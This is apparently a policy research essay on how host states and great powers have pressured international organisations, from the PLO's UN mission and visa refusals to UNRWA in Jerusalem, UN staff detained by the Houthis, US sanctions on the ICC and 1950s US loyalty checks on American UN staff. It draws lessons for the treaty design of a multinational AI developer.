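In 1974 the UN General Assembly invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to take part as an observer, and the PLO opened a mission in New York. In December 1987 Congress passed an Anti-Terrorism Act that made it unlawful for the PLO to keep an office in the United States. The Secretary of State had already said that closing the mission would violate the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement, which forbids American authorities to obstruct the travel of people the UN invites. But Congress had attached the Act to the law that funded the State Department, and President Ronald Reagan signed it.

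Section 21 of the headquarters agreement sends disputes to three arbitrators. The UN names one, the United States names another, and those two choose the third. The UN named its arbitrator in February 1988, but the United States did not name one. In March the Attorney General decided that he had to close the mission, and the American delegation told the UN that arbitration "would not serve a useful purpose" because the government was taking the matter to its own courts.

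The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. In *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate* (1988), the Court held unanimously that it did. The ruling took eight weeks, which is very fast for the Court. It reasoned that a state cannot escape a treaty by passing a law, and that a lawsuit to enforce the Act was no substitute for the arbitration both sides had accepted. The Court did not decide whether closing the mission would itself break the agreement, because the Assembly had not asked.

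The United States still did not arbitrate. A federal judge in New York, Edmund Palmieri, kept the mission open with a ruling on 29 June 1988, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*. He refused to order arbitration because he thought the President and Congress should decide how the government honours its treaties. But he had to interpret the Act. In American law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty only if Congress clearly intended it to. The Act did not mention the mission or the headquarters agreement. It applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", but Congress had expressly referred to treaties elsewhere in the same legislation. Palmieri concluded that the Act did not apply to the mission, and the government decided not to appeal.

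The ruling gives an organisation little security, because Palmieri accepted that Congress could override the agreement if it said so clearly. He cited a precedent from 1884, when the Supreme Court read a law against Chinese immigration narrowly to make it consistent with a treaty. Four years later Congress amended the law to undo the decision.

### Visas, from Arafat to the refusals of 2026

Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, addressed the UN General Assembly in 1974 (Deen, 2022, *The Day the UN General Assembly Abandoned its New York City Home*). When he asked to come again in November 1988, the United States refused him a visa on security grounds. It argued that Congress had approved the headquarters agreement on condition that the country could still protect its own security. The UN's Legal Counsel replied that the agreement contained no such exception.

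The Assembly urged the United States to reconsider. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, the United States saw "no basis for changing our decision". The Assembly therefore moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. The move was easy because a debate needs only a hall and interpreters, and the UN already had both in Geneva.

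In 2025 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials. The UN General Assembly stayed in New York and let him speak by video. The refusals continued in September 2026. The State Department's stated reasons included the Palestinian Authority's legal action against Israel at the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court (Lee, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*, 2026). The United States, as the UN's host, was in effect punishing a delegation partly for using the UN's own court. The UN Secretary-General said he deeply regretted the decision (Gulf Times, *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Abbas for annual meeting*, 2026).

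AFP's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026) cites Iranian state media reports that the United States also refused visas to members of President Masoud Pezeshkian's delegation, including his communications team. *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (Bociurkiw, 2026) reports that Uganda, which normally sends 30 to 50 officials, could send only five. Some of these refusals may reflect general immigration policy rather than a quarrel with the UN, but they affect the meeting in the same way.

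A host could do more harm to an AI developer in this way. A member's delegate can join a board meeting by video, but an engineer cannot work remotely on a model that the developer keeps on a sealed network. By refusing visas to one member's engineers, a host could shut that member out of the project without interfering with the developer's premises.

### Why nobody can make a host comply

Some of the UN's difficulty comes from how Section 21 is drafted. If the first two arbitrators cannot agree on a third, the President of the International Court of Justice can choose one, but nobody can choose the host's arbitrator if the host declines to. The Court considered a similar gap in 1950, when Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to name members of commissions under their peace treaties, and held that the UN Secretary-General could not fill it by appointing the third member himself.

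The host cannot block an advisory opinion in this way, but only the UN's main political organs, and bodies that the General Assembly has authorised, may request one. An AI developer outside the UN system would have to persuade the Assembly to request an opinion for it. An advisory opinion is not binding unless a treaty makes it so, as the atomic energy agency's immunities agreement does. The developer could not sue its host before the International Court, because only states can be parties there. The developer's other member states could sue, but only if the founding treaty gave the Court jurisdiction over such cases.

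Still, no one could enforce a binding award. Slovenia faced possible fines for seizing the European Central Bank's files because it belongs to the EU, but no comparable body can fine the United States or China. The UN Security Council can act on the International Court's judgments, but its five permanent members can veto any action against themselves. In 2019 the General Assembly recommended that the Secretary-General consider arbitration if the United States did not settle complaints about visas within a reasonable time, and the refusals of 2025 and 2026 came after that recommendation.

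### Moving a supercomputer from Reading to Bologna

An organisation that cannot make its host comply may still be able to leave. The closest precedent for moving large computers is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a treaty organisation based in Reading, England. It invited its member states to offer sites because its data centre there could not easily house the larger machines it expected to need, not because of any dispute with the United Kingdom.

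In March 2017 the members chose Bologna, where the Italian government and the region of Emilia-Romagna offered to convert part of a former tobacco factory. They hoped to have the computers running there by 2020. In January 2020 the centre signed a contract with the French company Atos for the new supercomputer, worth more than €80 million, not including the building. It opened the building in September 2021 and ran the two sites side by side before it began issuing its forecasts from Bologna in October 2022, about five and a half years after the members chose the city.

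The centre bought new supercomputers for its site in Italy and retired the old ones, which is usually sensible because the machines age quickly. Its headquarters stayed in Reading. An AI developer moving in the same way would have to find a second site, connect it to the grid and fill it with chips while the first site was still working. A large AI data centre needs far more electricity than a weather centre, so the grid connection alone could take years.

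### Would the threat to leave restrain a host?

Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips in its host state and 20,000 in a second country, with a copy of its model weights in each. If it abandons the main site, it can serve users from the second within hours, though fewer of them. Training its next model would take about 15 months there, compared with three months on all the chips at the main site. The developer would survive, but its rivals would overtake it, and the host's government could foresee this.

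The host's losses are also different from Egypt's. Egypt would have been left with an empty office. The host of an AI developer would be left with a building, a power supply and, unless it let them go, 100,000 chips. A government with AI companies of its own could rent the chips to them within weeks. Sending the weights abroad does not delete the host's copy either, so leaving would not undo a seizure that had already happened. (The next section deals with seizures by force.)

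The threat to leave should work better against slow pressure, such as refused visas, delayed building permits or new taxes. A host that wants early access to the models and a say in how the developer uses them has something to lose if the developer leaves. A small country without leading AI companies would lose the most, and the United States, where Forethought's plan would place half the computing, would lose the least. Even so, each small breach would hurt the developer less than moving would, so it would probably tolerate many of them, as the UN has in New York.

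The developer can make its threat more credible by paying for a second site before it needs one. This is expensive, and it puts a working copy of the weights within a second government's reach. An encrypted backup is safer, but the developer still needs computers to use it.

Under the 1980 opinion, a developer that closed its main site overnight would probably breach its duties to consult the host and give notice, unless the host had already seriously breached the agreement. Keeping a backup abroad is different, because it doesn't move an office or end an agreement. The developer should therefore send its first copy abroad as soon as it has a model to copy, when nobody could call it a departure.

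### What an exit clause would need

CERN's agreement with Switzerland allows either side to leave on two years' notice, which is less than half the time the weather centre needed. An AI developer's agreement should treat information and equipment separately, because one can leave in hours and the other may take years:

- The developer may copy its weights, code and data to another member state at any time, without notice or an export licence. Doing so does not count as moving its seat.
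- A host that wants the developer to go gives at least six years' notice. The developer gives two years' notice, or none if an arbitrator finds that the host has seriously broken the agreement.
- The developer's immunities, electricity supply and staff visas continue until it has removed its last machine and wiped whatever it leaves behind. The UN's headquarters agreement has a simpler version of this rule, which keeps alive the terms needed to wind up operations and dispose of property.
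- The developer may export its chips or sell them. The host may buy the building at a price that an independent valuer sets, but it may not keep the chips.
- The treaty names the arbitrators in advance. They can hear a case if the host stays away, and can give temporary orders within days.
- The host passes a law under which no later statute overrides the agreement unless it names the agreement. Parliament could still do so, but it would have to do so openly, which Congress avoided in 1987.

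The developer would also need a financial guarantee from the host, because arbitrators cannot force a government to obey their orders. The host could deposit roughly the cost of replacing the site with a bank in a third country, and the arbitrators could pay that money to the developer after a serious breach. This would make it unprofitable to force the developer out and keep its chips, but it would not deter a government that thought the weights were worth more than the deposit.

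## United Nations agencies and the International Criminal Court under war and sanctions

The WHO office in Alexandria and the PLO mission in New York both stayed open during the legal disputes over them. But those who control the territory can also ignore such disputes, as Israel has done with UNRWA in East Jerusalem and the Houthi movement has done with several UN agencies in Yemen. The International Criminal Court, by contrast, has the support of its host, the Netherlands, but sanctions by the United States, which never joined the court, are cutting it off from banks, software and American staff.

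### The refugee agency in East Jerusalem

The UN Relief and Works Agency (UNRWA) has run schools and clinics for Palestinian refugees since 1950. Its Sheikh Jarrah compound is in East Jerusalem, which Israel captured in 1967 and treats as part of its capital. Most other states and the International Court of Justice regard the area as occupied territory.

On 28 October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. One forbids it to run any office, service or activity on Israel's sovereign territory, in which Israel includes East Jerusalem. The other forbids Israeli officials to have any contact with it, and ended a 1967 exchange of letters in which Israel had agreed to help its work. UNRWA could no longer get visas for its foreign staff, so they had to leave when the laws took effect at the end of January 2025, without Israel sending anyone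 into the agency's compound.

In May 2025 Israeli authorities forcibly closed six UNRWA schools in East Jerusalem. On 8 December police and city officials entered the agency's Sheikh Jarrah compound, took furniture and computers, and replaced the UN flag with Israel's. The city said it was collecting about 11 million shekels of unpaid property tax. Later that month parliament passed another law to cut off the agency's water and electricity and take over its sites. On 20 January 2026 bulldozers began demolishing buildings in the compound.

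In August 2026 Israeli forces moved into UNRWA's training centre at Kafr Aqab, on the northern edge of Jerusalem. The National's *Israel swoops on UNRWA training centre in East Jerusalem* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had ordered the operation. NEWSru.co.il's *В Кфар-Акабе на севере Иерусалима начался снос комплекса UNRWA* (2026) reported that demolition began the same day. A senior UNRWA official called the centre the agency's last major facility in Jerusalem (Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026)). The city disputed UNRWA's claim that it had taken over another site, in Shuafat, and said it planned to open schools there for local people (The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*).

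### Israel's case, and the opinion of October 2025

Israel first argues that East Jerusalem is its own territory and that the Sheikh Jarrah compound belongs to the state. Even if this were right, it would not settle the matter, because Israel has been a party to the UN's 1946 convention since 1949. The convention protects UN property from expropriation and exempts it from direct taxes, even within a member's own territory.

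Israel also says that Hamas infiltrated the agency and that employees joined the attack of 7 October 2023. UN investigators found in August 2024 that nine employees might have taken part, and the agency dismissed them. The accusation is serious, but the convention has a procedure for it. The UN Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity when that immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. No rule in the convention removes a building's protection because some employees committed crimes.

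Israel's strongest argument is that it owes cooperation to the UN as a whole and can choose which UN bodies to work with. No state has to host an agency indefinitely, but under the 1980 advisory opinion on the WHO office in Alexandria, a host and an organisation must consult each other before ending the arrangement. Israel's second law prohibited its officials from such consultation.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had to the UN and other organisations in the occupied territory. On 22 October 2025 the Court held, by ten votes to one with Judge Julia Sebutinde dissenting, that Israel must fully respect the inviolability of UN premises there, including UNRWA's, and the immunity of the UN's property and officials. The 1946 convention continues to apply during armed conflict. The Court also found that Israel had not substantiated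 its claim that a significant part of UNRWA's staff belonged to Hamas or similar groups.

The UN Charter grants the organisation immunities "in the territory of each of its Members", and an occupying state could argue that land it occupies is not its territory. In its opinion, the Court still applied the duty to respect those immunities in occupied territory. The founders of an AI developer could avoid the argument by binding each member wherever its forces or officials exercise control, and by stating that the duty continues in wartime.

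Israel rejected the opinion, and its police entered the Sheikh Jarrah compound less than seven weeks later. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned Netanyahu that he might take the dispute back to the Court unless Israel repealed the laws and returned what it had taken. A second opinion would still depend on Israel to carry it out, but it could have more legal weight than the first, because the 1946 convention requires the UN and a member state to accept as decisive an opinion requested to settle a dispute between them.

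### Detentions and seizures in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, have controlled Sanaa, Yemen's capital, since 2014. Yemen joined the 1946 convention in the 1960s, but almost no government recognises the Houthis as Yemen's rulers, so the UN is asking a group that never signed the convention to obey it.

The Houthis began detaining UN staff in 2021 and seized 13 in a wave of raids in June 2024. The number detained has changed little in 2026. Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026) gave the UN's figure of 73 in June, and Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026) put the number at 77 in October, including former staff. The latest figure is around 70, some of whom the Houthis have held for years (Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026)).

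At least two have died in detention. The Houthis released the body of Mohammad el Shami, one of the 13, at the end of October 2026. His family said he had died about a month earlier and that they had only just learned of it, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). The UN has demanded an independent investigation and access to the others.

In October 2025 Houthi forces entered a UN compound in Sanaa, confined 20 people for about a day and took phones, servers and computers. They let the 15 foreigners in the group go. In January 2026 they removed communications equipment and vehicles from at least six UN offices that were unstaffed at the time. The people they have detained for long periods are overwhelmingly Yemenis, who have families in the country and no foreign government to bargain for them.

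The Houthis accuse the detained staff of spying for Israel and the United States, and say that immunity does not cover espionage. Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026) reports that on 23 August the Houthis sent at least six detainees to a special prosecutor, including a UN employee and a UN consultant. By October, eight aid workers faced a possible death sentence, according to Patrika. The Houthis' argument is partly right, because ordinary UN staff have immunity only for official acts, and spying for a government is not one. But in 1999 the International Court of Justice held that the Secretary-General normally decides whether an act was official, and that national courts may set his finding aside only for the most compelling reasons. Without this rule, any government could remove the immunity by accusing staff of something outside their official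 duties.

The UN has had little leverage to free its detained staff beyond its own presence. It suspended work in the northern province of Saada in February 2025, after the Houthis had detained eight more of its staff, and that September it moved its senior coordinator from Sanaa to Aden, where the recognised government is based. The World Food Programme ended its work in the north early in 2026 and dismissed its 365 remaining staff there. Withdrawing aid hurts hungry people far more than it hurts those holding the prisoners. The UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, travelled to Yemen on 25 November and repeated the demand for the detained staff's release.

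If an armed group seized an AI developer's site, the developer could make the stored model weights useless within minutes by destroying the encryption keys, if it had prepared to do so. But the engineers would still know how to train a model. Those with local families would be the hardest to evacuate, as in Sanaa, and a captor who wanted a working model would have more reason to hold them than the Houthis have to hold a food-aid officer.

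### Moving overseas in 1940

After the fall of France in June 1940 left Switzerland almost encircled by Germany and Italy, two international organisations in Geneva moved staff abroad before either could be seized. The International Labour Organization wanted to move to the United States, but the US government refused, so about 40 of its staff went to Montreal, where McGill University housed them. The League of Nations sent a small economics team to Princeton, though its Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, at first declined the invitation. The United States had never joined the League, so the team went as guests of private institutions. A reduced staff stayed in Geneva, and the labour organisation's headquarters returned there in 1948. Both bodies could keep working abroad because they needed little beyond people, papers and statistics. An AI developer would also need a data centre ready abroad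 and a rule on who can order the move, so that one hesitant official could not delay it.

### Why Washington sanctioned the Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Palestine is one of its 125 member states, but the United States and Israel are not. In November 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

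President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with Executive Order 14203. It relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat freeze property and forbid transactions. The order covers foreigners who take part in the Court's efforts to investigate or prosecute Americans, or citizens of certain allies, without the consent of their country. It also covers those who help people sanctioned under it.

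The first person listed was Karim Khan, then the Court's prosecutor. Others followed in batches, including the Court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a prosecution lawyer in August 2026 (ABC News, *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*, 2026). By then the list included nine of the 18 judges and four other officials (Duval, *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, 2026). *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), a post on a blog that tracks these lists, gives a total of 17. The other four are Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, and three Palestinian human rights groups.

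On 9 October 2026 the United States added the Court itself to its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cut off the Court's resources, "crippling its ability to operate". The Court's property in the United States or held by Americans is now frozen, and Americans may not deal with it without a licence.

The United States argues that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it. On this view, the Court has no authority over Americans or Israelis, and 125 other governments cannot create that authority by agreeing among themselves. American officials add that both countries' own courts can punish their soldiers.

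The Court replies that it has jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them. An American who commits a murder in France can stand trial there without the consent of the United States, and the Court's members have agreed to let it try certain crimes that they could have tried themselves. Its statute requires it to defer to a national court that is genuinely dealing with the case. The Court called the sanctions listing "an assault on the rule of law" (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026).

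The Court has the better argument on territorial jurisdiction, since the United States itself prosecutes foreigners for crimes on American soil. The American position is stronger on whether a state can pass this power to the Court for use against a non-member's serving leader, who would normally be immune in another country's courts. International lawyers disagree about that question. The sanctions do not depend on who is right, because an emergency order needs only the President's finding that the Court is a threat, and American judges seldom question such findings.

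### What the sanctions do to people and suppliers

US sanctions freeze a listed person's American assets and bar Americans from providing the person with services. The effects reach well beyond the United States because many everyday services run through American companies. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who was listed in August 2025, has described losing his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and having a hotel booking in France cancelled. His cards stopped working because Visa and Mastercard are American. Some European banks also avoid listed people, although no European law requires it. International payments in dollars normally pass through banks in the United States, and a bank that upsets the US Treasury risks losing access to those banks.

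American staff of the Court face a different threat, because the order applies to them wherever they live. An American who helps a listed colleague can face up to 20 years in prison, and DAWN (2026), a rights group in Washington, points out that this penalty could now apply to someone who handles the Court's payroll. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the Court's American employees had been warned of possible arrest if they travelled home, and that six senior officials had left. Eric Iverson, an American who was prosecuting crimes in Darfur, had to sue the US government over whether he could continue. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from applying the order to two American human rights advocates, on free speech grounds. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the listed judges are also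 suing. Governments can press their own nationals on an international staff in other ways, as the United States did with loyalty checks at the UN in the 1950s.

The best-known effect of the sanctions is disputed. The same Associated Press report stated that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and the company said it had been in touch with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Khan lost his mailbox in both accounts, but it is unclear whether Microsoft cut him off or the Court did so to protect everyone else's service. For a customer the difference is small, because in either case a US order led to an official in The Hague losing his email.

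In autumn 2025 the Court took the precaution of paying staff their salaries for the rest of the year in advance. It also confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a package of open-source programs assembled by a company that the German government owns. Anyone may run and modify open-source software, so no supplier's government can withdraw it. Word processing and email are fairly easy to replace this way, but banking is harder because a bank is useful only if other banks will deal with it.

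### Where the Court stands now

The listing of October 2026 came with four licences, named in a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions (*Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign*, 2026). One allows activities that keep the Court running, but only for 180 days, until early April 2027. The others cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and matters concerning the Court's detainees. The State Department presented the 180 days as time for the Court's members to show progress on American concerns. Companies are also supposed to use this period to end their business with the Court (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’*).

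Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom objected jointly. Forethought's draft treaty for an AI developer lists five of these eight countries as founding members, along with the United States.

### Why the agreement with the Netherlands could not help

The Court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands contains protections that earlier organisations struggled to obtain. Dutch police may not enter the Court's premises without consent, its archives are inviolable, and its property is immune from seizure. The United States has not breached these protections, because it is not a party to the agreement, the Court's founding statute or its separate treaty on privileges and immunities. The Court also has no protection under the US International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, because Congress has not extended the act to it.

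The sanctions also operate through private companies, whose conduct the agreement does not cover. An American order to an American software company is directed at that company, and a Dutch bank that closes an account is making a commercial choice. Agreements of this type usually let an organisation hold money in any currency and move it freely, but that provision restrains the host government and does not oblige any private bank to accept the organisation as a customer.

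The Netherlands could respond to the sanctions through EU law, but it cannot do so alone. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids companies in the EU from complying with foreign sanctions that it lists, and lets anyone harmed by such compliance claim damages. The European Commission can add the sanctions on the Court to that list without approval from EU governments or the European Parliament, although either can object. It has not done so. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option". On 9 November 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called it a last resort, and the Commission had no date for activating it (EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute* (2026)).

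*The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the European Commission to act before the 180-day licence expires. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) makes the same request and warns that European banks, technology firms and insurers that serve the Court could face American penalties themselves.

The statute's record is poor. The EU extended it to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large European companies left Iran anyway. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons, though if the evidence suggests that sanctions were the cause, the company may have to prove in court that they were not. A company can also ask the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if refusing would seriously harm it. Duval expects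 the statute to work better this time, because the ICC's caterers and electricity suppliers have much less to lose in the United States than a bank trading with Iran had. That is plausible for caterers, but less so for banks and software companies with large American businesses, which are the hardest suppliers for the ICC to replace.

### What a great power could cut off from an AI developer

A court under sanctions can keep working, slowly, with paper and a few banks willing to serve it, but an AI developer buys its most important equipment from a handful of companies. Besides sanctions, the United States has export rules that require licences for advanced AI chips, including chips made abroad with American technology or software, which covers practically all the leading ones. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Europe can therefore need a US licence. The table shows how quickly each kind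 of cut-off would disrupt the developer's work.

| Dependency | American tool | When it would hurt | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud computing | Sanctions list | Within days | Own the machines, in a member state |
| Payments | Sanctions list; caution of foreign banks | Days or weeks | Account at a member's central bank; contracts in other currencies |
| American staff | Sanctions list | At once | A second person trained for each key post |
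| Chip software and repairs | Sanctions list; export rules | Months | Spare parts, in-house repair team, open-source software |
| New chips | Export licences | A year or two | Large early orders |

Suppose twenty states, without the United States, set up an AI developer in the Netherlands. It owns 100,000 American-designed chips and rents more from an American cloud company to serve its users. One in six of its engineers is American. On a Friday, the US Treasury adds the developer to its sanctions list with no transition period. By Monday, the cloud company has switched off the rented chips, and users have lost much of their service. The American engineers have to stop work or risk prosecution. The developer's bank freezes transfers while the bank's lawyers review the order.

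The chips in the developer's own data hall would keep working. If 5% failed each year and the developer could not replace them, it would still have about 86,000 after three years. By then, its competitors would have bought newer chips that each do several times as much work. The developer would keep its model but lose its place at the frontier, even though no official had entered its premises.

Owning the hardware is therefore the most valuable precaution, and Abecassis and colleagues were right to warn against relying on foreign-owned computers. Ownership may protect less in future. American legislators have proposed requiring exported chips to be able to report their location, and a chip that needed regular approval from its maker to keep working would expose installed machines to sanctions too. A developer should not buy chips with such a feature unless it controls the feature.

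Payments are easier to secure than the Court's troubles suggest. The host's central bank could hold the developer's money and pay its staff and local suppliers, and the treaty could require this from the start. Electricity companies and builders with no American business would probably keep working with the developer, for the reason Duval gives for caterers. Chip designers and cloud companies would stop, because the American market is worth far more to them than one customer.

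Other governments control parts of the supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need, and China dominates the refining of several metals that electronics depend on. A developer whose members included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to respond to a cut-off by withholding its members' supplies. That might deter Washington, but those governments would have to risk their own companies' American sales for the sake of a joint laboratory. When the Criminal Court was listed, they stated strong disagreement but have so far left a statute unused, which gives little reason to expect them to take that risk.

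American membership would remove the immediate motive for sanctions, but only while it lasted. Members could promise in the treaty never to apply sanctions or export controls to the developer, its staff or its suppliers, and to continue existing supplies for some years after a withdrawal. The United States would need an Act of Congress exempting the developer from the President's emergency powers to secure that promise, because an order under those powers can otherwise override an earlier treaty in American courts.

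A cut-off is less dangerous than a raid in one way, because the sanctioning government slows the developer down but obtains no copy of the weights, and it can lift the sanctions later. A developer forced to choose might reasonably prefer a host that would never enter its building, even with less access to American suppliers, to a site in the United States with all the chips it wanted. But it could not then stay at the frontier for long unless its members had already secured several years' supply.

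## American loyalty checks on United Nations staff: can a home government compel its nationals?

American sanctions on the International Criminal Court can reach its American employees in The Hague because a government keeps much of its authority over citizens who work abroad. The United States used that authority over American UN staff for more than thirty years. In the early 1950s it was both the UN's host and, according to Time, the home state of about 2,000 UN employees.

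### Questions about the Communist Party

When states founded the UN, the United States wanted the Secretary-General to choose staff freely, and it neither recommended nor vetted Americans for UN jobs. But in the autumn of 1949 the State Department, worried about American communists at the UN, secretly agreed with Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, to comment on some employees and applicants. Matthews (1953), then acting secretary of state, described the arrangement to American diplomats in *Circular airgram*. Secrecy rules kept the comments very brief. Lie believed he had no power to dismiss anyone for being a communist, so he had to find other grounds in the staff regulations.

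In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York began investigating American UN staff, and congressional subcommittees joined in. They asked about espionage and Communist Party membership. Several employees refused to answer, relying on their right under the Fifth Amendment to the US constitution not to incriminate themselves.

Lie ordered his staff not to discuss official UN business. According to Finkelstein's *Plate Glass and Politics*, the acting chairman of the Senate subcommittee complained that this obstructed its work. But joining a political party was a private act, so UN immunity gave employees no grounds to refuse questions about it.

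By February 1953 the grand jury had charged nobody, though it had criticised the UN and the State Department. Lie had meanwhile suspended the employees who refused to answer, or put them on leave, and asked an American, a British and a Belgian lawyer for advice. They advised him to dismiss active members of the US Communist Party. According to *U.N. Judgment Day*, a polemic against the tribunal that later heard the cases, they also thought that refusing to answer for fear of self-incrimination justified dismissal. Lie dismissed the employees. Laugier (1953), writing in the French newspaper *Combat*, also criticised him for letting the United States investigate UN staff on the organisation's premises. Those premises were inviolable, so investigators could work there only because Lie allowed it.

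President Harry Truman signed *Executive Order 10422* (Office of the Federal Register, 1953) on 9 January 1953. Its preamble cited the three lawyers' advice. Under the order, as Truman's successor amended it that June, the UN sent Washington the name of every American it employed or was considering hiring. Officials searched government files, and if they found anything "derogatory", the FBI investigated the person fully. A loyalty board then advised whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government, and the Secretary of State passed the advice to the UN.

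Formally, the Secretary-General still decided whom to employ. Matthews cited this in defending the order, but he also warned that Congress might otherwise withhold money from the UN or make it a crime for Americans to work there without clearance. He expected most other members to support the lawyers' advice only if they thought American support for the UN depended on it.

### Why the UN had to pay

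Twenty-one of the Americans who had lost their jobs took their cases to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which at the time heard disputes between the organisation and its staff. United Nations (1953) reports that the tribunal ruled for eleven of them that August. It awarded compensation to seven and ordered the UN to take back the other four. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie in April, used a power in the tribunal's statute to refuse to take them back, so the tribunal awarded those four compensation too. He also asked the General Assembly for wider powers over staff, including a ban on political activity other than voting. By then, some other governments had begun to send him information about their own nationals.

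The eleven awards came to $179,420, an average of about $16,300. The United States protested and asked the Assembly to overrule the tribunal, according to Time's *Defeat for the U.S.* The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay.

In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay the tribunal's awards. The tribunal's statute made its judgments final, and the Assembly could remove a member only if all the other members thought that person unfit. The tribunal was therefore a real court, and its judgments bound the whole UN, including the Assembly.

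The opposing governments relied on the Assembly's control of the budget, but the Court held that the power to approve a budget does not include a right to refuse debts the organisation already owes. The governments also argued that the Assembly could not create a body with power to bind it, but national parliaments often create courts that can bind them. The Court inferred the power to set up the tribunal much as it had inferred the UN's right to bring a claim over Bernadotte's murder. The UN is immune in national courts, so its staff needed somewhere else to bring their disputes.

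The Assembly could still change the tribunal's statute for future cases, and had already done so on the day it put its question to the Court, when it limited compensation in most cases to two years' net base salary. The opinion therefore made it costly for the head of an organisation to give in to a government, but none of the eleven got their jobs back through the tribunal.

The UN's educational and cultural agency, UNESCO, had a similar dispute in Paris. Peter Duberg, an American official, refused to appear before the loyalty board or answer its questions. UNESCO's director-general, Luther Evans, also an American, then declined to renew Duberg's contract. In 1955 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also heard UNESCO's staff cases, ruled for Duberg. It held that Evans could use his power over contracts only in UNESCO's interest, not to carry out one member state's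 policy. Other American staff won on similar grounds, and in 1956 the International Court upheld the tribunal's right to hear the cases.

Duberg's case is the more useful precedent for an AI developer, which would probably hire many engineers on short contracts. A government would find it much easier to have a contract quietly lapse than to have someone dismissed.

### Two Americans challenge the checks

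The programme mostly affected hiring. *Hinton v. Devine* (Troutman, 1986) quotes evidence to Congress that, by 1963, organisations had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds but had decided in "many instances" not to select a candidate for that reason.

Americans eventually defeated the programme in their own courts. David Ozonoff, a doctor, had passed a full FBI investigation in 1970 before writing a study for the World Health Organization, and he wanted to work there again without a second investigation. Stephen Breyer, who later dissented in *Jam*, ruled for him in *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al., Defendants, Appellants* (1984). The board could count "advocacy of revolution" and advocacy of sedition against a candidate, and Breyer held that such vague terms would discourage lawful political speech. He limited the ruling to people applying to the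 WHO.

William Hinton, a farmer who wrote books about China, had worked for the UN's food agency in Inner Mongolia. He received clearances in 1980, 1981 and 1982, but the next one took about twenty months, and he lost the 1983 job. The government argued that international staff were "de facto" representatives of the United States. It also wanted to stop an organisation from assuming that an American with unusual political views fairly represented American interests on a "balanced" team. In April 1986, Judge Troutman concluded that the government was using "loyalty" to mean political orthodoxy. He found the whole order unconstitutional and prohibited the government from enforcing it.

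Neither court relied on the UN Charter, and both left open whether the President has any power to screen Americans for international jobs. Ozonoff and Hinton won because the US Constitution protects free speech. A citizen of a country without independent courts to enforce such a right could not have won this way.

### What staff independence and immunity cover

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government. It also commits each member state to respect the international character of their work and "not to seek to influence them". A government that gives a UN employee orders about official duties therefore breaches the Charter, even if the employee is its own national.

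Immunity is narrower, because most staff have it only for official acts, but it also applies against their home state. In 1989 the International Court confirmed this second point for experts working for the UN, after Romania stopped one of its own citizens, Dumitru Mazilu, from travelling to Geneva to present his work.

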